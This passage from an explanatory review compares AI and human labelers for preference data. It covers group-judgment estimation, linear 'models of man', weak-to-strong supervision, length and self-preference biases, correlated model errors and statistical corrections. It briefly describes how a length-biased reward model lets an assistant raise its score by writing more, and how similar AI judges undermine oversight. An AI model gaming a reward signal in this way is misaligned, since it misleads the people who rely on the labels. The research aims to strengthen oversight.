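For each of the three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model had a lower error than a single estimate from a person. People tended to guess too low, while the models' estimates were less biased and sometimes too high. For women's judgments, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct labels. That comparison slightly favours the direct labels, because the researchers drew them from the ratings that made up the reference.

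Adding more human estimates helped at first and then levelled off, as the formula predicts when people share a bias or their errors are correlated. Running the same model repeatedly helped only a little, because its estimates hardly varied. Averaging models from different developers reduced the error a bit more, but the average was often worse than the best single model. Choosing a good model mattered far more, because the differences between models, which came mainly from bias, were large enough to determine whether a model beat people.

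### Why the human estimates were worse

Amin and colleagues divide bias into two parts. An estimator may picture the wrong mix of people in the group, which gives a representation bias $\mu_r$, and may then misjudge how those people would react, which gives a processing bias $\mu_p$. The squared total is

$$\mu^2 = \mu_r^2 + \mu_p^2 + 2\mu_r\mu_p$$

A man estimating how women judge a comment about harassment might think mainly of women who object less than average, and might also rely on his own higher threshold for objecting. If each bias lowers his estimate by 0.1, the total bias is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, twice the sum of the two biases squared separately. In a language model, one bias may come from the original training text and the other from later safety training, so they are less likely to shift the estimate in the same direction.

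The results partly fit this account. Women were considerably worse than men at estimating men's judgments, while men had less trouble estimating women's. The model's error was fairly similar for the two groups. But the researchers measured only total bias, so the experiment cannot show that the two parts reinforced each other. A simpler possibility is that the women knew less about what men find toxic.

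The instructions also affected the models' bias. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, generally became more accurate as the prompt added definitions of toxic language and of each toxicity level. Adding three example comments with their true percentages improved its accuracy further but made GPT-5.1 less accurate. Models may also do better when asked for a percentage than when asked to play a member of the group. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models described a group's range of opinions more accurately than they simulated it through role-play.

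### Narrow groups and rare groups

Amin and colleagues tested 16 models on DICES-350, the set of chatbot conversations that over a hundred crowdworkers had each rated for safety. All 16 became less accurate as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally higher for less common groups. For example, they were higher for Black raters than for White raters.

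In another sequence, however, the error fell for several models as the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to Generation Z men with at most a high-school education. The researchers suggest that the training data may represent these men well even though the category is narrow.

Some of the rise in error for narrow groups may occur because they have fewer raters, which makes the raters' average a less reliable measure of what the group thinks. Amin and colleagues traced the rise for GPT-5.1 to bias, but a few unusually strict raters in a small group could make the model look biased. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the Generation Z groups also shrank at each step while the error often fell. DICES-350 contains no human estimates of other people's judgments, so these results don't show whether people would have done better.

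The toxicity comments allow a more direct comparison. A model can have a low average error by accurately predicting how toxic people in general find each comment, even if it can't predict how groups differ. The researchers therefore also tested whether estimators could predict the gap between two groups on each comment. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual gaps.

| Estimator | Men and women | Men and non-binary people |
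|---|---:|---:|
| People estimating their own group | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 0.31 | 0.07 |

No model differed significantly from people in predicting the gap between men and women. People predicted the gap between men and non-binary people significantly better than all three models in the table, but GPT-5.1 with low or medium reasoning effort did about as well as people. The non-binary group supplied far fewer ratings, so its figures are less certain. There was almost no gap between women and non-binary people to predict, and no estimator found one.

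The best correlations in this test were only about 0.35, so neither people nor models did well. GPT-4 had failed a similar test on racial groups in Movva and colleagues' study. A model's skill at estimating one group's average is therefore poor evidence that it can identify how that group differs from others.

### Longer reasoning and later training

Several models became less accurate when they wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering. For example, 89% of non-binary raters found a comment containing the words "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic, but Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode on, estimated that 42% would. Its written reasoning was that the insult was aimed at men and not at non-binary people. The model had switched from predicting how people would react to applying a rule about who the target was, which Amin and colleagues call criterion drift.

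In the reported cases, reasoning lowered the models' estimates, and whether this improved accuracy depended on how high the estimates were without it. The true average for non-binary raters was 63%. Qwen3 8B averaged 79% without reasoning, so lower estimates made it more accurate. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano already averaged 61% and 59%, so lower estimates made them less accurate.

This is compatible with the finding by Movva and colleagues that GPT-4 matched the average safety rating better when it analysed a conversation first. They measured correlation, which, unlike squared error, doesn't change when every estimate shifts by the same amount. An extra reasoning step can therefore improve a model's ranking of comments and still make its percentages less accurate.

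Amin and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and train it on preferences. Their figures for two models are below.

| Model and measure | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B: size of average bias | 0.009 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 3 12B: variance | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Ministral 3 14B: size of average bias | 0.017 | 0.092 |
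| Ministral 3 14B: variance | 0.008 | 0.0005 |

After post-training, variance fell by a factor of 33 in Gemma and 16 in Ministral, while bias rose in both. For a single estimate, the fall in variance mattered more, so the post-trained models still had lower total error. Post-training may partly explain Lambert's rule of thumb that AI labels are low-noise and high-bias.

The bias figures are averages over all the comments, so estimates that are too high for some cancel estimates that are too low for others. The untrained Gemma's bias of 0.009 may therefore mean only that its mistakes had no common direction, and doesn't show that it was nearly right about each comment. Even so, a developer who averages many estimates should care less about variance and more about the bias that post-training can add.

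### Models of a single judge

The models in these experiments did not learn from the people they were compared with, so the results cannot show how a model could become more accurate than the people it learned from. Psychologists had studied that question decades earlier with much simpler models. They fitted an equation to an expert's own judgments and then checked whether the equation was more accurate than the expert.

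Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged how psychotic or neurotic 861 psychiatric patients were, based only on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to choose the weights, so each model was trained only on one psychologist's ratings.

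He then compared both with the diagnoses. The equation was more accurate than the psychologist it modeled for 25 of the 29 psychologists, although the typical gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31. The result mostly held on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the equations were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

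A standard formula from this research shows where the gain comes from. The psychologist's correlation with the diagnosis is

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

and the equation's correlation is just $r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$. The terms are as follows:

- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings.
- $R_e$ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses.
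- $G$ is the correlation between those two weighted sums.
- $C$ measures what the psychologist gets right that no weighted sum can capture, such as a telling combination of scores.

For the typical psychologist, $R_s$ was 0.77, $R_e$ was 0.46, $G$ was 0.68 and $C$ was 0.08. Replacing the psychologist with the equation raises $R_s$ to 1, which adds about 0.07 to the correlation, but it also removes the second term, which lowers it by about 0.05. The equation was more accurate because the gain from removing inconsistency was slightly larger than the loss of skill. If $C$ had been high enough, the psychologist would have been more accurate.

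The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35, which was better than the typical equation. Fitting an equation to that average lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise and cancelled some of the consistent mistakes that differed between psychologists. An equation fitted to one psychologist preserves that person's consistent mistakes.

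Neither method removes mistakes the psychologists shared. A simple formula based on real diagnoses reached 0.44, so the average of 29 psychologists still missed information in the scores. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about what a piece of information is worth, a model of them will reproduce it.

### Is it the judge's wisdom or just consistency?

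Goldberg's explanation was that the equation keeps a judge's sound strategy and drops the random error. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, challenged the claim about strategy. If the judge's strategy matters, an equation with the judge's weights should beat one with random weights. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan had built thousands of equations that weighted each piece of information in the right direction but by a random amount. They also tried weighting every piece equally. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

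| What people predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

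The models of judges beat the judges on all five tasks. But random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better on four of the tasks, and equal weights did better on all five. The judges mainly contributed knowledge of which information mattered and in which direction. Their views on how much each piece mattered added little, and most of the benefit came from applying any sensible rule consistently.

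A consistent AI labeler that outperforms crowdworkers may have learned something subtle from people about what makes an answer good, or it may know a few obvious criteria and apply them every time. Higher accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Testing the labeler on pairs where the obvious criteria point to the wrong answer would help, because a labeler that relied only on those criteria would get these pairs wrong.

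Dawes knew of one published exception, a study by Libby in which bank loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. When Goldberg rescaled some financial ratios with very skewed distributions and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. A model can therefore do worse than the person it copies just because its equation has the wrong form.

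Later reviews found that the advantage is common but modest. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks. Models of judges were more accurate than the judges on 42 tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07 (95% confidence interval: 0.01 to 0.13). *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008), a larger review of 249 task settings, also found an advantage for the models, but its size varied widely between tasks.

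The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, which would make sense if novices are less consistent. The pattern with AI labelers is similar, in that their advantage over crowdworkers is much better established than their advantage over trained experts. But the confidence intervals for novices and experts overlap, and Kaufmann and Wittmann did not find clear evidence that expertise made a difference.

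### Choosing the most common move

A weighted sum of 11 scores is far simpler than a language model. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied a neural network of the same general kind as language models, trained to predict moves in records of human chess games. Although it learned by imitating these players, it sometimes played better than all of them. Chess is a useful test because a win doesn't depend on anybody's opinion.

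Their explanation concerns temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks its less likely options. If the model gives move $i$ a probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ it plays that move with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the people it learned from did. As the temperature approaches 0, it gets closer to always playing the most common move, much as if all the players had voted. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature can make a model better than the players it imitates, and they test this experimentally.

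Whether the model is more accurate than the players depends on how their mistakes are distributed. For example, 40% of players might find the best move in each of two positions. In the first, the other 60% might split evenly between three blunders, while in the second they might all make the same one.

| Chance that the model plays the best move | Three different blunders | One shared trap |
|---|---:|---:|
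| Temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| Temperature near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature turns the same 40% chance of success into 100% in the first position and 0% in the second. A model that imitates a varied group of players can play better over a whole game if most positions are like the first, because even a player who blunders often will usually do so in different positions from the other players.

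A model has less room to improve on its labelers when they choose between only two answers. Mistakes cannot spread over several wrong options, so the better answer needs more than half of the labels. An AI labeler that reports only its most likely choice behaves like the chess model at a temperature near 0. The soft labels that Lee and colleagues used preserve how the probability is split between the two answers, and the reward model then does the averaging.

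### A student that knows more than its teacher

In both the chess and the voting examples, someone has to supply the right answer often enough for it to win. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) concerns a different case, where a more capable model trains on labels from a less capable one. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. The stronger model could become more accurate than its teacher, rather than only copying it, if it already has relevant knowledge from its earlier training and the imperfect labels are enough to show it which task to perform.

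A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), works out conditions for this to succeed. The teacher must do reasonably well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning that labels it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. The student must also stop training before it starts to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

For tasks in which the models predict a quantity, and under certain assumptions, the paper proves that the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree:

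$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement between them}$$

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student's disagreement with the teacher is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. If the student copies the teacher exactly, the disagreement is zero and no improvement is guaranteed.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. A student that disagreed with its teacher by adding random mistakes would be worse than the teacher. The result is useful when the student can represent the right answers but cannot easily represent the teacher's errors. Goldberg's equations were similar, because a weighted sum of test scores could not represent the effect of a psychologist being tired on a particular afternoon. A large neural network is much more flexible and can learn the teacher's errors if it trains on them for long enough.

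AI labelers that never trained on the crowd's labels can also benefit from knowledge learned elsewhere. Some messages in Törnberg's party-guessing task required facts that hardly any crowdworker would know. Averaging more workers' answers wouldn't help if none of them knew those facts, but a model may have read something by a person who did.

A model that only removes noise from a group's judgments should do no better than a very large vote of that group, which gives a rough way to separate the explanations. On the DICES conversations, GPT-4 matched the average rating only about as well as one and a half crowdworkers would, so its result can be explained without any information the crowd lacked. In Törnberg's American sample, by contrast, GPT-4 beat the majority votes of both political science experts and crowdworkers. Unless too few people voted to remove most of the noise, GPT-4 must have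 used information about American politicians that most of those experts and crowdworkers lacked.

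## How much of the agreement comes from biases that models share?

An AI labeler can match a reference label because both are right or because both make the same mistake. Mistakes that are biased in the same direction do much more harm in training than random ones.

Suppose people have labeled 1,000 pairs of answers once each, and 80% of the labels favor the better answer. Flipping 200 of the labels at random lowers that share to 68%, which is still a clear majority. Now suppose that the shorter answer is better in 500 of the pairs, and that all 200 flips are in those pairs and change the label from the shorter answer to the longer one.

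| Share of labels for the better answer | Shorter answer is better | Longer answer is better |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original labels | 80% | 80% |
| 200 labels flipped at random | 68% | 68% |
| 200 labels flipped towards the longer answer | 40% | 80% |

A reward model trained on the last row learns to prefer the worse answer in half of the pairs. It also learns to favor longer answers, because the longer answer wins 70% of all 1,000 labels with the one-sided flips, compared with exactly half with random flips. The assistant can then raise its score on almost any question by writing more.

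### Length and position

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of a small model's answers to three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. They ran every pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a draw. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always picked it. The longer answers may have been better, so this isn't necessarily a bias.

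Saito and colleagues therefore turned to HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers had already chosen between two answers. The crowdworkers tended to pick the longer answer too. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had picked the longer answer, but much less often when they had picked the shorter one. Saito and colleagues used this gap to measure bias, which was 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5.

So people share this bias, but GPT-4 had more of it. The shared part raises measured agreement. If crowdworkers pick the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a program that only counts words will agree with them 60% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and its researchers. The excess can be hard to see in an overall agreement rate. In the following example, both labelers agree with people on 75% of pairs:

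| | Agreement when people chose the longer answer | Agreement when people chose the shorter answer | How often the labeler picks the longer answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labeler with little length bias | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Labeler with a strong length bias | 88% | 55% | 71% |

The figures from Saito and colleagues are for 2023 models and may not hold for current ones. Length bias also varied a lot among those models. Saito and colleagues describe a test by Zheng and colleagues that padded answers by repeating list items. The padding fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 less than 10% of the time. In another study, GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries on some criteria. A developer would have to measure length bias for each labeler and task.

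Position bias is easier to deal with. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) found that nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leaned towards the answer marked "A" even when the prompt told them not to. People sometimes favour a position too. But if the order is random, a choice based on position will match a person's choice only about half the time, so this bias usually lowers agreement with people. It can raise agreement between models that see the answers in the same order. Running both orders and averaging, as Lee and colleagues did, removes most of the problem without any human labels.

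### Preference for a model's own answers

Language models tend to rate their own answers above those of other models. Saito and colleagues point out that this bias matters less in RLAIF, where both answers usually come from the same model. It matters more when a developer uses an AI labeler to compare different assistants.

Choosing a labeler from another company doesn't fully solve this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and how similar two models' answers were:

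$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would give the same answer, based on the probabilities they assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than would be expected from their accuracy.

All nine labelers gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. This held after controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice questions.

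*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how shared mistakes can bias a labeler even if it doesn't recognise its own style. A labeler that would get a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it, and mark the right answer as wrong. In the paper's tests, labelers therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

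Crowdworkers have no such tie to a particular model, so this bias should usually make an AI labeler agree less with people and more with similar models. The exception is when people make the same mistake.

### Social desirability

Social-desirability bias is the tendency to give survey answers that sound acceptable. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for a similar tendency in three small open-weight models, using tweets that people had already labeled. The table shows the results with a plain prompt.

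| | People's labels | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful tweets that the model missed | – | 31.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Other tweets that the model called hateful | – | 23.9% | 60.4% | 53.3% |
| All tweets labeled hateful | 43.0% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Tweets labeled as against abortion | 67.5% | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Zephyr's total for hate speech is exactly right, but only because its misses and false alarms happened to cancel out. It mislabeled 27% of the tweets, which a researcher who checked only the total would not have noticed.

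Averaging the three models would give 63% for hate speech, 20 points too high. On abortion, all three labeled too many tweets as neutral, and their average would be 39%, while the true figure was 67.5%. Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Telling Mistral to pay attention to safety and fairness lowered its abortion figure further, to 37.1%. Letting it reason first raised the figure to 53.9%, but the same change made Qwen's estimate worse.

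It isn't clear that social desirability caused these errors. Kotte counts both reluctance and eagerness to call a tweet hateful as forms of the bias, so almost any tendency to err in one direction would count. The models may have applied a different definition of hate speech from the people who labeled the tweets. Kotte also tested no frontier models. But the audit shows that models with similar overall scores can err in opposite directions.

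Kotte did not compare the models with individual crowdworkers. In the safety ratings that Movva and colleagues studied, GPT-4 was stricter about prejudice than crowdworkers were, which suggests that this kind of bias lowers agreement with people.

Of these four biases, only the preference for length seems likely to have made AI labelers look much better when people supplied the reference labels. Most comparisons with crowdworkers used reference labels from people or public records. A bias that only models have would make an AI labeler look worse in those comparisons, so it can't explain why AI labelers did better. Such a bias becomes a serious problem when other models supply the reference labels.

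### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Agreement among AI labelers from several companies is weaker evidence that a label is correct if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. Among 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a harder set of questions with more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

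Some wrong options are tempting to everyone, so not all of the agreement comes from similar training. But mistakes were more similar among models from the same company, and among more accurate models, even those from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, and question difficulty explained little of it.

The cause is still unclear. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models trained to follow instructions, and Amin and colleagues found that post-training made estimates steadier but more biased. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the correlation between three small models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, after extra preference training.

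A formula from survey research converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelers and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models came from seven families, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6.

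In Kohli's main task, nine models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority was the reference label. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had made independent mistakes, the vote would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent.

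The results were similar for pairs of chatbot answers. The nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes, and their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. On the sentence task, asking models to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

People make correlated mistakes too, but Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on these tasks. The estimate is rough because the panels were simulated by drawing from the pooled human labels, which also determined the right answers.

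A panel of models can be useful even when its members' judgments are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on an e-commerce task and found that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual member. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

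Hossain and colleagues tested newer models on 400 pairs of answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. These figures imply that when one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

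The correlation between frontier models and small open-weight ones was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for just GPT, Claude and Grok. The small models were much less accurate, which limited the benefit of their less correlated votes.

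Treating correlated votes as separate observations also makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and compared two statistical tests on the same votes from ten small-model labelers. In the most affected category, the difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once.

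The correlation of 0.56 may be too high, because a wrong reference label makes every model that labels the pair correctly look wrong. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong, and each model makes independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs. Each model will then appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report this for the small models, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs anyway. Kohli had avoided this version of the benchmark because language models had supplied some of its reference labels.

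Wrong reference labels are unlikely to explain all of the agreement, though. On Kohli's clearest items, where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 votes.

### ContentBench: models grading models

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a set of tests for whether cheap models can do interpretive coding. The first test contains 1,000 short posts about academic research in five categories: sarcastic criticism, sincere criticism, sincere praise, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure. In one sarcastic post, the writer is "genuinely thrilled" by a finding that holds up as long as participant 12 stays in the sample.

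Haman built the test in four steps:

1. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote half of the posts. The prompt asked for posts that people would find easy to interpret but that a standard language model would find hard to label.
2. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 labeled each post independently, and Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed.
3. For half of the test, the agreed label also had to match the category that the writer had been asked for. For the other half, Haman kept only sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread.
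4. Haman read all 1,000 posts with their labels and checked for obvious mistakes.

Haman then tested 59 models, and the best cheap ones matched 97% to 99% of the labels. By comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 79.6% on the half that had not been selected against it.

But this doesn't show that cheap models are as good as human coders. If all three frontier models misread a kind of sarcasm in the same way, their mistake is recorded as the right answer, and a cheap model that makes the same mistake is marked correct. Two of the three also helped write the posts, so a model may score well because it is familiar with how models write sarcasm. Haman's check offers some protection, but he saw each proposed label as he read, and no second person labeled the posts independently.

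The rule that all three models must agree also removes disputed cases, but it removed only 18 of the 518 candidates for the balanced half. The posts were probably already clear, because the prompt had asked for one main point per post and for text that people could easily interpret, but real comments are often less clear.

Some evidence suggests that the high scores do not come only from similarities between models from the same developer. The top four models were all from Google, which also made one of the three reference models, but models from Zhipu, Alibaba and Meta scored above 98%. For the balanced half, the labels can also be checked against the category requested for each post, although this check depends on a model having written a post that fitted the category.

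Haman describes the scores as agreement with a documented procedure, not as proof that models match trained coders. A simple next step would be to have people label the posts without seeing the existing labels. If their labels also matched 97% to 99% of the existing ones, shared model bias would be a much less plausible explanation for the scores.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

The main reply to these concerns is that a developer can still use a biased AI labeler. If people label a sample of the same items, the developer can estimate the bias and remove it.

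This is easiest for a total. Suppose a labeler correctly flags a share $t$ of hateful tweets and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. If it flags a share $q$ of all tweets, the true share of hateful tweets is

$$\frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

For Mistral in Kotte's audit, this gives $(0.752 - 0.604)/(0.949 - 0.604) \approx 0.43$, which is necessarily correct because the two rates come from the same tweets. In practice, a researcher would estimate the rates from a small human-labeled sample, and errors in that sample can shift the result by several percentage points. If the sample put the false-alarm rate at 55% instead of 60.4%, the corrected figure would be 51% instead of 43%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that also uses these two rates in its estimate.

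Correcting a total doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Cleverer ways of combining several models' labels don't help much either. Kohli tried weighting the models by their accuracy, among other methods, and the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote among models whose errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted labels to choose a voting method for each of eight datasets, and they ended up with a plain majority vote every time.

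Preference training needs a correction that reaches the assistant itself. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, propose one for DPO, the method that trains an assistant directly on preference labels. An AI labeler labels all the pairs, and people label some of them. Let $\ell(z)$ be the training loss on a pair with label $z$, where $\hat z$ is the AI label and $z$ is the human one. The corrected loss is

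$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labeled}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labeled}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big]$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on $N$ AI labels. The second part uses the $n$ pairs labeled by both people and the AI to estimate how much the AI labels distort that loss. A pair whose two labels agree adds nothing to the estimate. If the AI labeler keeps choosing longer answers where people chose shorter ones, subtracting the estimate pushes the assistant back towards shorter answers. The weights $w_i$ adjust for cases where the human-labeled answers came from a different model.

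Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting assistant can fall short of the best one. The part of the limit that depends on human labels grows with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is how often the AI labeler and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement therefore halves the number of human labels needed to keep that part the same.

In the main experiments, a fifth of the pairs had both a human label and an AI label, and the rest had only an AI label. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the assistant's answer to a reference answer.

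| Training | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---:|---:|
| No preference training | 48% | 44% |
| Mixed labels without correction | 65% | 55% |
| Mixed labels with correction | 79% | 67% |
| Human labels on every pair | 80% | 68% |

The correction recovered nearly all of the benefit of human labels. But Xia and colleagues made the "AI labels" by flipping 40% of human labels at random, so the experiment tested the method on random noise rather than the bias it is meant to correct. They also didn't report results for an assistant trained only on the human-labeled fifth, so it's hard to know how much the AI labels contributed.

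Another of their experiments is closer to the real problem, because the labeling errors came from a real model and may well have been systematic. A small Qwen model acted as the AI labeler and a larger one stood in for people, and they agreed on 62% of pairs. The correction raised the win rate from 72% to 79%, compared with 84% when the larger model labeled everything. But the larger model also judged the final answers, so no people were involved at any stage. A stronger test would correct an actual AI labeler with labels from people and have other people judge the assistant.

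### How many human labels a correction saves

The better AI labels predict human labels, the fewer human labels are needed. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer one assistant to another. By a standard result, even with unlimited AI labels and the best possible weighting, the developer needs $1 - r^2$ times as many human labels as it would without AI labels for the same precision, where $r$ is the correlation between AI and human labels. If each assistant wins about half the time, $r$ is about twice the agreement rate minus one.

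| Agreement between AI and human labels | Human labels still needed |
|---:|---:|
| 60% | 96% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 85% | 51% |
| 95% | 19% |

At 60% agreement, as in Xia and colleagues' main experiments, AI labels would save only 4% of the human labels. Training an assistant is a different problem from estimating an average, but such a small saving is a good reason to want the missing comparison with human labels alone. Lee and colleagues' AI labelers for summaries agreed with people on 63% to 78% of pairs, which would save between 6% and 31%.

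Kohli and Haman both report a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half when the labeler is no more capable than the model it evaluates. An evaluation that would take 1,000 human labels without an AI labeler would still take at least 500. Developers face this limit whenever they test their best model, since they have no better one to use as the labeler. The proof is about evaluating models, so it doesn't directly limit how many human labels a developer can save in training.

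All of these corrections move AI labels towards the judgments of whoever supplied the trusted labels. If an AI labeler picks the longer answer 71% of the time and crowdworkers pick it 60% of the time, correcting with crowdworkers' labels will bring the AI's rate down to about 60%, even if careful experts would pick the longer answer only half the time.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, face a similar problem when they try to separate a model's own errors from those caused by an ambiguous task. They have two extra people do the same task and use those people's error rate to estimate how many of the model's errors come from the task. If the people and the model each make one type of error on 20% of items, half of the model's errors of that type count as ambiguity. The method compares only how often each type of error occurs, not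 whether people and the model err on the same items. It would also count a shared preference for long answers as ambiguity. To detect that bias, a developer would need reference labels that are based on facts or come from experts who don't share the preference.

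## Does the advantage hold on tasks unlike the training data?

Language models learn from so much public text that few labeling tasks are entirely new to them. Suppose an AI labeler and a group of crowdworkers both have to pick out the news reports that describe a protest. If the model does better, familiarity could have helped it in three ways:

- Contamination. The reports and their published labels were in the model's training data, so it may reproduce some answers from memory. Labels that nobody had published when training ended rule this out.
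- A common kind of task. Even if the reports are new, the model has seen a great many examples of news sorted by topic. Testing this requires tasks that are rare in the training data, or the same task in a language with less text online.
- An ordinary concept. If the researchers mean by "protest" what newspapers mean by it, a model can ignore the codebook and still get most labels right. Testing this requires the same reports with a different definition.

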